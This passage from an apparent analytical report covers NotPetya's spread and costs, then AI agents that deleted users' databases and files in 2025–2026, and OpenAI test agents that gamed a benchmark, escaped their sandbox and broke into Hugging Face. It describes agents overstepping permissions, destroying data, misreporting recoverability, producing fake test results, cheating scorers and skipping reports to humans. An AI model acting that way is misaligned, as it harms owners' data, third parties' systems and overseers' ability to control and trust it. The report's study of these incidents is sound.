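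Inside a company, NotPetya had two main ways of moving from one computer to the next. One, EternalBlue, worked only on machines without Microsoft's patch. The other relied on Mimikatz, a tool that a French programmer had written to demonstrate a weakness in Windows. It read the passwords of recent users from a computer's memory, and NotPetya tried them on other machines. The podcast Darknet Diaries explains that a computer shared by many employees can yield many passwords, possibly including an administrator's. *Pirates without Borders*, a Federal Reserve study (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), points out that NotPetya could therefore take passwords from an unpatched computer and use them to enter patched ones. A company that had patched nearly all its computers could still lose most of them.

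The payload encrypted the computer's files and the index that Windows uses to find them, then displayed a demand for $300 in bitcoin. Paying was useless because the attackers had no system for keeping track of the keys. They had collected only about $10,000 by 4 July, according to *NotPetya (2017)*, Minárik's entry in an online guide to international cyber law. He thinks the ransom demand was most likely a cover for sabotage.

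In Ukraine the attack disrupted ministries, banks, the Kyiv metro, the main airport and the postal service. The radiation monitoring system at the Chernobyl nuclear plant went offline. The government announced on 28 June that it had halted the attack, but Oshchadbank, a large state-owned bank, was not fully working again until 3 July.

### Across borders on company networks

NotPetya spread through internal networks rather than searching the whole Internet for victims as Slammer had. Minárik writes that its makers intended this, probably to keep it more targeted. If so, this was a built-in limit that largely worked as designed, but it restricted the type of network and not the country. An internal network may cover a single office in Kyiv or, at a multinational, the whole world. Stuxnet's payload, by contrast, checked for particular machinery before it acted.

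Maersk, the Danish shipping company, had M.E.Doc on a computer in Odessa because it filed tax returns in Ukraine. NotPetya spread from that computer to the company's port terminals in Los Angeles and New Jersey. FedEx, the drug company Merck and the food company Mondelez also had operations in Ukraine but suffered most of their losses elsewhere.

Network segmentation, a limit outside the software itself, could have kept the damage in the Ukrainian offices. It divides a network so that a computer in one part can reach only what it needs in the others. Maersk's IT managers had warned of poor segmentation, missing patches and outdated systems. Some of the company's servers still ran Windows 2000, which Microsoft no longer supported. Maersk had planned and budgeted for a redesign but never carried it out. Steinberg and colleagues report that the work did not count towards the targets that determined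 IT executives' pay.

The British advertising group WPP lost only about $15 million. Crosignani and colleagues attribute the limited loss to WPP's systems not being fully integrated, though most IT departments would consider that a problem.

SANS Internet Storm Center's *Petya?* (2017), an advisory from the day of the outbreak, recommended installing Microsoft's patches, segmenting large networks and restricting administrator accounts. Each measure would have helped beforehand but could do little for a company that NotPetya had already infected, and nobody found a kill switch like the one in WannaCry.

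### Seven minutes at Maersk

The day before the attack, an administrator with authority over Maersk's network had logged on to the server running M.E.Doc. Those credentials were the first that NotPetya stole there, according to Adam Banks, then Maersk's head of technology, quoted in Computer Weekly. Within seven minutes NotPetya had infected 55,000 users' computers and 7,000 servers, and had more or less run out of machines to infect. If the number had grown at a steady rate from a single computer, it would have doubled about every 26 seconds, which is slower than Slammer but far too fast for a person to stop.

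Maersk's staff took about two hours to disconnect the global network, according to Steinberg and colleagues, or six to eight hours, according to a talk by Banks reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025). By either account, most of the infections had happened long before they finished. Eight of the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office still worked.

The attack paralysed 17 of Maersk's 76 port terminals. Crane operators could not load or unload ships, lorries queued outside, and refrigerated containers needed temporary power to keep their contents from spoiling. The booking system was down too, so employees took orders by WhatsApp and personal email and kept records on paper. Ships at sea operated normally.

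Maersk's chief executive, Soren Skou, told investors that affected terminals could not move cargo for up to two days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (2017). The same article reports that Maersk's Los Angeles terminal was closed for longer, from 27 June to 1 July.

### The surviving directory

Maersk had backups of most of its servers, but not of Active Directory, the Microsoft system that lists a network's users and computers and determines what each user can access. The directory ran on about 150 servers called domain controllers. Each held a copy of the directory and could restore another that broke down, so Maersk had not planned for losing all of them at once. NotPetya wiped every controller connected to the network.

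One controller had been offline because of a power cut at an office in West Africa. Steinberg and colleagues place the office in Ghana and say its Internet connection was too slow to send the data, so an employee carried the drive to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who flew it to Britain. Banks remembers a 48-hour power cut in Lagos, Nigeria, and a company jet collecting the drive. Maersk's security chief, Andy Powell, also places the surviving copy in Lagos, according to Zeus News' *Serendipity intervened to rescue world's largest shipping conglomerate in 2017*. The drive left Africa from Nigeria in both versions, which may explain the confusion. Banks estimated that finding the copy saved up to four weeks.

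Maersk retrieved the directory and designed a new Windows installation within three days. By the ninth day it had rebuilt the directory and 2,000 laptops, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#GartnerSEC*. Maersk had planned to send the installation to its offices on USB sticks, but no shop had enough. Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte sent the files over their own networks to local offices, where staff copied them onto sticks. Microsoft broke NotPetya's encryption, but only one machine at a time, so Banks chose to rebuild. Skou said Maersk had lost no data.

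Estimates of the recovery time range from two weeks to three months, probably because they measure different things. Skou said business was back to normal after two weeks. Steinberg and colleagues report that rebuilding 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs took ten days and the full recovery nearly two months. Deloitte's *Delivering sustainable transformation* gives five weeks for rebuilding all of the company's technology, and Banks said the business took three months to get fully back online.

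The cost to Maersk is also disputed. In August 2017 the company gave investors an estimate of $200 million to $300 million, which its annual report narrowed to $250 million to $300 million, according to FreshPlaza's *Maersk experiences increasing turnover on growing container market*. Steinberg and colleagues report that some Maersk staff suspected the official figure was too low. In 2025 Banks put the cost at $700 million, not counting lost revenue.

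Maersk's own range is the better estimate of its loss in 2017 because it comes from reports to shareholders at the time. Banks was speaking eight years later, and the article about his talk includes numbers that cannot be right, such as a computer system that was 65% on Maersk's premises and 45% in the cloud. His figure might include later spending on better systems, but the article does not break it down.

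### Losses that companies reported

Crosignani and colleagues searched company filings and more than 4,500 newspaper articles for listed companies that NotPetya had hit directly. They left out Ukraine and Russia. They found both a loss and customer and supplier data for eight companies.

| Company | Reported cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | $670 million | Lost sales, manufacturing and repair costs in 2017 |
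| FedEx | $400 million | Lost revenue at its subsidiary TNT Express, and repairs |
| Maersk | $300 million | Lost revenue, repairs and other unusual costs |
| Mondelez | $180 million | $84 million for investigation and repairs, the rest lost sales |
| Reckitt Benckiser | $117 million | About 1% of annual sales |
| Nuance | $92 million | $68 million in lost revenue, $24 million for repairs |
| Beiersdorf | $43 million | Apparently mostly sales delayed by a quarter |
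| WPP | $15 million | Cost before insurance |

These add up to about $1.8 billion, but the total mixes different kinds of loss. A lost sale costs a company less than the sale price, because the company saves the cost of making and delivering the product. A sale delayed to the next quarter costs it very little. On the other hand, Merck's figure covers only 2017. Later reports put its loss at $870 million, and it eventually claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers.

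### Where the ten billion comes from

The usual estimate of the total damage, $10 billion, comes from an August 2018 Wired article by Andy Greenberg. He cited a White House assessment, which Tom Bossert, President Trump's former homeland security adviser, had confirmed to him. The White House's public statement in February 2018 mentioned only "billions of dollars". The government does not appear to have published its calculation, so outsiders cannot tell which losses it included. Later works that give the same figure, such as Steinberg and colleagues' case study, are not independent evidence for it.

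The companies' own numbers account for less than a third of the total. The sum is about $2.9 billion if we use Merck's insurance claim and add a reported $384 million for Saint-Gobain, a French maker of building materials. The other $7 billion or so would have to come from smaller or unlisted companies, public bodies, and organisations in Ukraine and Russia.

Skou told investors that NotPetya had attacked about 7,000 companies. If he was right, the remaining loss averages about $1 million per company, which is plausible for a bank but high for a small firm that had to reinstall Windows on a few computers. The total was probably several billion dollars, and one official estimate is $10 billion.

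### Losses passed on to customers

Crosignani and colleagues also estimated how much NotPetya cost companies it never infected. They used a database of business relationships to identify 233 customers and 320 suppliers of the eight companies in the table. They then compared each customer's profits before and after the attack with those of similar firms that did not buy from any of the eight. In their example, two American firms of similar size make medical equipment. One ships its goods with Maersk, which had a Ukrainian subsidiary, and the other uses Evergreen, which did not. If their profits moved in parallel until 2017 and then diverged, the attack is a likely reason. The full sample contained 15,781 firms from 2014 to 2018.

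The customers' operating profits, as a share of assets, fell by 1.3 percentage points compared with similar firms in the same country and industry. That is about a quarter of the typical firm's profit rate, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 2.5 points.

Customers with one to four suppliers in the affected company's industry saw a drop of 2.9 points, and those with five or more saw none. Many customers borrowed from banks to get through the disruption, and some later replaced the affected supplier. The study found no significant effect on the eight companies' suppliers or on their customers' own customers.

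Crosignani and colleagues estimate that the customers lost $7.3 billion, four times what the eight companies reported losing, and call this estimate conservative. The fourfold ratio also appears in the version published in the Journal of Financial Economics in 2023.

The $7.3 billion estimate is much less reliable than the finding that customers lost money. A footnote lists the numbers used to calculate it but not the method. According to the study's summary data, the customers had combined operating profits of about $558 billion a year, and 1.3% of that is $7.3 billion, so the authors probably calculated it that way. But profits fell by 1.3 percentage points relative to assets, which is different from a 1.3% fall in profits. Applied to the customers' combined assets of about $9 trillion, a fall of that size would mean a loss of about $118 billion, which is hard to believe. The statistical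 model gives small and large customers equal weight, so its average is weak evidence about the largest customers, which held most of the assets.

The $7.3 billion and the $1.8 billion add up to close to the White House's $10 billion, but the sum doesn't confirm that figure, because the study leaves out Ukraine, where the attack did the most damage, and nothing indicates that the White House counted customers' losses.

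Other evidence that losses were passed on is anecdotal. The head of an American trucking association estimated that the disruption at Maersk's ports cost truckers tens of millions of dollars that nobody reimbursed. Maersk did compensate some of its own customers, paying at least one of them a seven-figure sum.

### What the attackers intended

Ukraine's security service blamed Russia for NotPetya on 1 July 2017. In January 2018, press reports said the CIA had concluded that the GRU, Russian military intelligence, was responsible, and Britain and the United States publicly accused Russia the following month. In October 2020, a US grand jury indicted six GRU officers over NotPetya and other attacks. Russia denied involvement and pointed out that NotPetya had hit Russian companies as well. Even if the accusations are right, they do not show how far the attackers meant NotPetya to spread.

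Three days after the attack, the security company ESET concluded that the attackers were targeting Ukrainian businesses and had underestimated how far their program would spread. Crosignani and colleagues also write that it spread beyond its target "inadvertently", though their study does not examine whether the spread was intended. The damage in Russia supports this view, because NotPetya hit the state-controlled oil company Rosneft and the gas company Gazprom, which Russian planners would presumably have tried to protect if they had foreseen it. NotPetya's restriction to internal networks also suggests that the attackers wanted some limit on its spread.

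ESET's estimate that 80% of infections were in Ukraine seems to support the same conclusion, but it was made the day after the attack and may reflect where ESET had customers. Maersk alone had about 62,000 infected machines, most presumably outside Ukraine. If all of these were in the other 20%, Ukraine must have had at least 248,000. That is possible, but the 80% may be a share of companies or of ESET's own detections rather than of all infected machines.

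Steinberg and colleagues believe that Russia meant to punish both Ukrainian companies and foreign companies that did business in Ukraine. The choice of M.E.Doc fits this, because anyone who used it was probably paying taxes there. But M.E.Doc was also an obvious way into purely Ukrainian firms, so the attackers could have chosen it without any interest in foreign ones. Steinberg and colleagues mention US intelligence reports of retaliation against businesses operating in Ukraine, but they argue mainly from Russia's motives that the attack was a deliberate message to foreign companies. A Ukrainian police official suggested instead that the worldwide spread was meant to distract from a more specific attack on Ukraine.

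Alternatively, the attackers may have known the program could spread abroad and not cared. They had seen WannaCry spread around the world using the same exploit six weeks earlier, and had then combined that exploit with a method that worked on patched machines. Nicholas Weaver, who had helped analyse Slammer, noted that the attackers already had remote control of computers running M.E.Doc and gave up that access to launch the attack. They could have used the access to choose victims more carefully. The White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate", which fits indifference better than a plan to punish particular companies.

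The most likely explanation seems to be that the attackers did not care about damage abroad, since this accounts for both the crude limit on spreading and the damage in Russia. But no public evidence from inside the operation confirms it. If the attackers miscalculated, most of the damage abroad was outside NotPetya's scope. If they wanted to punish foreign firms, Maersk was within its scope and Rosneft probably was not. If they did not care, they never set a clear limit that the program could exceed.

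### Was it an act of war?

Property insurance commonly excludes losses from war, because a war can produce more claims at once than an insurer can pay. After NotPetya, some insurers argued that this exclusion applied because a government had carried out the attack. A worm can also produce more claims at once than an insurer can pay, and insurers now have a similar worry about AI.

Mondelez claimed $100 million from Zurich, which refused to pay, citing an exclusion for hostile or warlike action by a government. Mondelez sued in Illinois in 2018. The companies settled during the trial in 2022, so the court never ruled on the exclusion.

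Merck's insurers refused its claim of about $1.4 billion on similar grounds. A New Jersey trial court ruled for Merck on the exclusion in a decision made public in January 2022, and an appeals court upheld it in 2023. The judges held that the exclusion required military action, and that a cyberattack on a drug company going about its ordinary business did not qualify, even if Russia was behind it. Merck settled with its remaining insurers in January 2024, shortly before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case.

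## 2025–2026: AI agents that damaged their own users' systems

NotPetya was designed to destroy data, but the AI agents that deleted databases and files in 2025 and 2026 were doing ordinary work for the data's owners. The owners had given the agents access themselves, often more than they realised. Most of the evidence comes from users who had just lost their data and from companies defending their products, though the two sides agree on more of the facts than their tone suggests.

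### A code freeze at Replit

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, an online community and events business for people who start software companies. In July 2025 he experimented for 12 days with Replit, a service whose AI agent builds software from instructions in ordinary language. He declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change anything. The agent deleted his live database despite repeated instructions to make no changes, according to the *SaaStr* page of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. According to the newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs, the database held records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

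The agent could do this because Replit did not yet keep software under development separate from the production database, the database that a finished product uses. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote that what the agent did "should never be possible", and the company began to separate the two automatically. Fortune (2025) reported that it also developed a mode in which the agent can only plan. Before these changes, Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction, and nothing prevented the agent from breaking it.

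Afterwards the agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, was impossible. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked, according to his posts as LatestLY reproduced them. He reported both the deletion and the recovery on 18 July, so he was probably without the data for a day at most. The engineer Vanlightly points out that Lemkin recovered his data by going against the agent's advice. If he had believed it, he might have abandoned a database that Replit could still restore.

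Nobody seems to dispute the deletion, but accounts of the recovery differ slightly. Fortune reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while The Epoch Times' *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reported that Masad described a "one-click restore". NDTV reported that Masad promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation.

Why the agent did it is less clear. When Lemkin pressed it to explain, it answered that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. Lemkin accused it of lying, and a Replit spokesperson later blamed "hallucinations", the usual word for a language model's confident errors. The agent's answer is weak evidence for either view, because a language model writes such an explanation after the event, in reply to an angry question, and the explanation may have little to do with what caused the action.

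### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, destroyed the company's production database and its backups. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the next day.

The agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It found that some login credentials did not match and decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. It needed a token to do this, a string of characters that a program uses like a password. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses and did not know that it could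 also delete data. The agent sent Railway a single request, and the volume was gone nine seconds later. The volume held PocketOS's production data, and Railway kept PocketOS's ordinary backups in the same place.

The agent arguably exceeded its scope when it took a token that nobody had given it for this job, and it certainly did when it deleted the volume. It later wrote to Crane that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. This explanation has the same weakness as the Replit agent's, but it fits the sequence of events.

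Several limits failed. The agent's written instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them, although the rule, as the agent quoted it, was about commands for managing code. Crane reasonably concludes that such instructions are only advice to the model, and that the systems it connects to must enforce the limits. Railway's system carried out the agent's request without requiring confirmation. Users who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the API, which the agent used, deleted volumes immediately.

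On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. He restored it and spent the day helping his clients rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails. Some newer clients were missing from the database, but the payment system kept billing them.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes of the deletion. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. On Sunday, Crane announced that it had. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (ABC News) that Cooper's team restored the data within 30 minutes of Cooper contacting Crane. PocketOS had waited about two days for the repair.

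Railway employee Abdelwahab replied for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He explains that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs.

Crane wrote that every Railway token carried full authority and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious. Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a fully privileged token, while Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway. These explanations could all be partly right, since the accident required both an agent that would use the token and a token that could delete the database.

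Crane may also have been lucky to get his data back. On 13 April, eleven days before his accident, another Railway customer lost a volume through the same kind of request. In the Railway support forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, an employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. If Railway kept disaster backups for everyone, that customer's data might have been recoverable too. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days, which may have prompted Railway to search more thoroughly for his data, though the two cases could also have differed technically.

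Abdelwahab thinks the underlying problem is that an agent acts on its interpretation of a task, which can drift from what the user meant. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its agents had treated routine coding instructions as giving them broader permission than anyone intended.

### An outage at Amazon Web Services

Amazon's cloud computing division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had an outage in mid-December 2025. It affected Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the outage lasted 13 hours. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to the system. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to GeekWire's summary of the report and Amazon's response.

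Amazon published an unusually sharp rebuttal. It attributed the outage to "user error", in this case a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) that allowed more than it should have. The company argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It called the interruption brief, without giving a duration, and said no customer had contacted it about the interruption.

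Amazon did not deny in its rebuttal that Kiro deleted the environment. The misconfigured role explains why the agent could delete it, but not why it did. An ordinary tool would have done so only if somebody had told it to, though Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have caused the same outage. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that the agents had an operator's permissions and that nobody had to review their changes. After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access, which suggests that it too saw a gap in its supervision.

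Neither side mentions any lost data. If the Financial Times is right about the duration, the harm to customers was 13 hours without a spending report in one region, which GeekWire places in mainland China. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that such outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

The newspaper also reported a second outage involving an AI tool. Amazon called this claim "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, outside AWS. The company therefore disputed where the outage happened but did not deny that there had been one.

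### Why the size of the loss depends on recovery

The main harms from deleting data are that somebody has to redo the work done since the newest surviving copy, and everyone has to manage without the data until it is restored. The agent's action determines neither how much work is lost nor how long the data is missing. PocketOS had lost three months of bookings with the backup that Crane found, but only a weekend with the copy that Railway found the next day. If PocketOS had made a daily backup somewhere the token could not reach, it would have lost at most a day's bookings to the same nine-second deletion, plus the time needed to restore the data.

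William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. When he came back, Claude had left a message saying it had accidentally deleted his final syllabus for autumn 2026 and a set of class notes from 2023. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reports that he recovered the files from Dropbox, a file storage service.

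The finished season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality television programme, disappeared from a server weeks before its planned premiere on 22 November 2026. The production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to the server shortly before, and sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the agent deleted the files. Digital Trends reported that the broadcaster, TV4, confirmed the deletion and blamed human factors and a failed backup system, but did not rule out that AI played a part. The raw footage survived, so hundreds of people can edit the season again, though a working backup would have saved them most of that work. TV4 has moved the premiere to 2027.

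A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's permissions do not extend to it. Railway's off-site copies survived because the agent could not reach them, much as Maersk's last copy of its network directory survived NotPetya because it was offline. The owner also has to know that a copy exists. Lemkin's agent told him there was none, and Crane spent a weekend believing that his newest one was three months old.

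Restoring a backup does not undo every kind of damage. The advisory group NHI Mgmt Group lists runaway spending, exposed passwords and silent data corruption among the losses agents have caused. An exposed password is still exposed after the database is restored. Owners usually notice a missing database within minutes, but they keep backing up silently corrupted data until someone discovers the damage. Replit's agent also produced fake data and false test results, according to the AI Incident Database, and a user could easily have taken those for real ones.

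### How many accidents, and how large

For *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the security company Cyera reviewed 7,246 publicly reported AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. It kept 344 that it could verify, that were relevant to companies and in which an agent had done damage. In 188 of these, or 2.6% of all the incidents reviewed, an AI system directly harmed an organisation without any outside attacker. That averages nearly six cases a month.

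Cyera sells security products, including one for supervising AI agents, so it gains if companies see these accidents as a distinct and growing danger. Its total also depends on which accidents it considered verified and what it counted as damage. A larger problem is that it could count only accidents that somebody had made public. Crane posted about his because he was angry and wanted help, but a company that restores its database from a recent backup has little reason to tell anyone.

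A 2026 survey for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, suggests that most cases stay private. In it, 53% of organisations reported that their AI agents had exceeded their intended permissions, and 47% reported a security incident involving an agent in the past year. Zenity, another company that sells security for AI agents, commissioned the survey. An agent that opened the wrong folder would presumably count towards the 53%, so that figure is a poor measure of damage. But if it is even roughly right for companies in general, the 188 public cases are a tiny fraction of the total.

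Few reports give a figure for the loss. Crane mentions an earlier deletion involving Cursor that cost $57,000. The largest counted loss in any of these accidents came from a fault on Amazon's shopping site on 2 March 2026, though the fault's connection to AI is doubtful. It showed customers the wrong delivery times at checkout and caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*. At a guess of $50 an order, that would be $6 million in sales, some of which Amazon would have recovered when shoppers tried again. Larger losses may well have gone uncounted or undisclosed.

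This was one of several outages that Amazon's retail managers reviewed that month. NDTV, citing a report based on internal documents, linked one of them to Amazon's AI coding assistant, Q. Amazon acknowledged that one outage involved an AI tool but did not say which outage it was. It said that an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki, and that the company's systems had then let the mistake spread further than they should have. It also said that none of the outages involved code written by AI. Fortune (2026) reported that the Financial Times had seen two versions of the document for the review meeting, and that the later one no longer included a reference to AI-assisted changes. Even if the 2 March outage was the one involving the tool, it differed from the deletions at Replit and PocketOS because a person acted on the tool's advice.

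None of these figures shows whether agents cause more accidents than people do. Engineers also delete production databases, and an agent that makes ten times as many changes as an engineer could have more accidents even if each change is less likely to cause one. A fair comparison would need the number of accidents per change for both. Amazon is in a good position to make that comparison because it employs many engineers and runs its own agents. According to The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*, the company says it has seen no "compelling evidence" that incidents are more common with AI tools, but it has not released data that would let outsiders check.

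## 2026: AI agents under test that reached other people's systems

Jer Crane and Jason Lemkin had chosen to use an agent, but in 2026 several AI companies found that agents they were testing had got into computers belonging to organisations with no part in the test. In the best-documented case, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face over a weekend in July.

Two long reports describe it. One is OpenAI's own, and the other is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report.

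### Tasks that nobody could do

On 7 July OpenAI began a new run of ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can break into software. In each task, the agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a program and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in a sandbox. It ran them without the filters that restrict cyberattacks in its public products, to measure the most that the models could do.

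Many of the tasks were impossible by mistake. A flaw in a program doesn't always give an attacker a way in, and it can be hard to tell in advance whether it does. In one task, the program threw away the output of the flawed code, so exploiting the flaw could never reveal the flag. Wijk and colleagues report that the ExploitGym team estimated that 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever answered 198 of the tasks (22%) correctly. Both figures could be right, since an agent may get the correct flag by a route other than the one the task named.

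An agent stops once it solves its task, but one with an impossible task can keep looking for other ways to pass. OpenAI had given some agents far more computing time than its customers can buy, and many ran for days. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to start probing its surroundings. The agents later discussed tasks with each other on a shared message board, and 93% of those tasks were among the 198 that no model had solved.

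About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

### From a message board to Hugging Face

On 8 July some agents found they could leave notes for each other in a shared internal service. About 1,200 agents joined this message board, and by the end of 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to produce flags without solving the tasks. But they believed the scoring program would check how each agent had obtained its flag, so they began looking for a way to deceive it. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI was not using any such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully on the first night without involving anyone else's systems.

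The agents turned to Hugging Face because it hosts data about AI tests that might show how the scorer worked. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Early the next day the same agent found a flaw in Hugging Face's own systems, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in.

OpenAI's account puts more weight on stealing solutions to the tasks. The two motives overlapped. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 wanted information about the scorer, 89 wanted solutions or other agents' records, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. An AI model classified the agents' motives, and the investigators didn't have time to check the results carefully.

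About 700 agents took part, at most a few per cent of those OpenAI had launched, but most of the launched agents never used the message board. Of the 533 that were active on it while the attack was accelerating, more than 90% joined the attack. The 90% figure is the better guide to what these models do when they get the opportunity.

OpenAI reports that its agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process datasets for the live site. They took full control of at least one underlying machine and downloaded four private collections of code. Less than 13 hours after first running code on a worker, they had administrator-level access in more than one group of machines. They edited some of Hugging Face's private source code, but the change never reached the live site.

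The agents used other organisations' property as a base for the attack. They took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the public. They stored stolen credentials in a user's account at another company, which OpenAI doesn't name. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where staff later deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

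Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. California's attorney general estimated that the attack had lasted roughly two and a half days, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Hugging Face's record starts earlier, on 9 July, and contains 17,613 actions, according to a summary by the blogger Dubach.

The attack had already lost most of its force before Hugging Face acted. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including those coordinating the others. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents' control shut them down, but could not find out what. If so, luck may have limited this accident more than any defence did.

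### Warnings in May, June and July

OpenAI did not learn that its agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. Hugging Face had announced on 16 July that an unidentified AI agent had broken in. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged odd activity inside OpenAI, and staff investigating it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. OpenAI publicly disclosed its agents' role on 21 July.

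It had missed several earlier chances to notice. On 12 May an agent in training needed a file it could not reach and left a note in the shared service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and began adding their own. By 26 May some agents had got onto the internet through the same service, and around then an internal team saw the notes and some forbidden internet access.

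On 27 June a security alert led OpenAI's responders to an earlier ExploitGym run, in which agents were again using the service as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic brought the service down, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the flaws it knew about and let the tests resume on 7 July. The next day the agents reached the internet again through a previously unknown flaw.

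OpenAI admits that the people in charge of incident response did not understand what the message board meant. They repaired the service but left the impossible tasks, the long running times and the model's behavior unchanged. Knight Capital made a similar mistake after a smaller accident in 2011, when it fixed one desk's system and did not investigate further.

Outsiders judged OpenAI more harshly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on them. In a letter from several states, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) complained that OpenAI had never confirmed that its test environment was actually isolated.

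### Limits the agents saw and disregarded

The records of the agents' reasoning, which Wijk and colleagues examined in August, show that the agents knew they were doing something wrong. In July this was still unclear, and Fortune (2026) suggested that they might not even have thought of the work as cheating.

The instructions told each agent to use only the flaw named in its task, and warned that it would fail if it used any other method. OpenAI's report does not give the exact wording, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, so it is unclear whether the instructions mentioned outside systems. One agent still recognized that these were off limits, writing, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but reasoned that its task was impossible, that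 its peers were doing it, and that it should continue.

A few agents held back. One found the malicious datasets that others had uploaded, judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using its stolen credentials but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third suggested e-mailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get into a system. Although these agents were already breaking into a company, the decision not to send the e-mail shows that they could recognise a limit and obey it.

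None of the agents told a human. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six that considered it. Some of these reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others reasoned that they had no way to report, though they didn't look for one.

Failing to see a limit is a different fault from seeing it and going ahead. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database wrongly guessed that the deletion would affect only a test copy. A clear label on the data might have stopped it. At least some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could judge what was in scope but were not disposed to act on that judgement. Repeating a rule to an agent that already understands it may not help much.

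Instructions do still seem to have some effect. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often its models attacked out-of-scope systems during ExploitGym when they were given the standing instructions and surrounding software of its public coding product, which encourage a model to stay within bounds. The rate fell to less than 1% of its previous level. These are preliminary results from a company that wants to reassure its customers, and they don't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the software. If they hold up, the same models would be much safer in ordinary use than they were in the test.

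OpenAI also searched its training records for the source of the behaviour and found that broken tasks had rewarded agents for completing them in unintended ways. In one, an agent had to give a post on a practice social media site a particular time, but the site offered no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received full credit. Training strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, and this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. OpenAI had unintentionally taught the model to get around limits that blocked a task. The independent investigation did not cover the training, so this explanation rests on OpenAI's account alone.

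The attack was partly a correlated failure, because nearly all the agents ran the same model, and copies with the same training responded alike to the same broken tasks. The message board made matters worse by letting them share what they found. One agent made a discovery on the morning of 11 July, and hundreds had it by the afternoon. Seeing so many others take part then became a reason to join.

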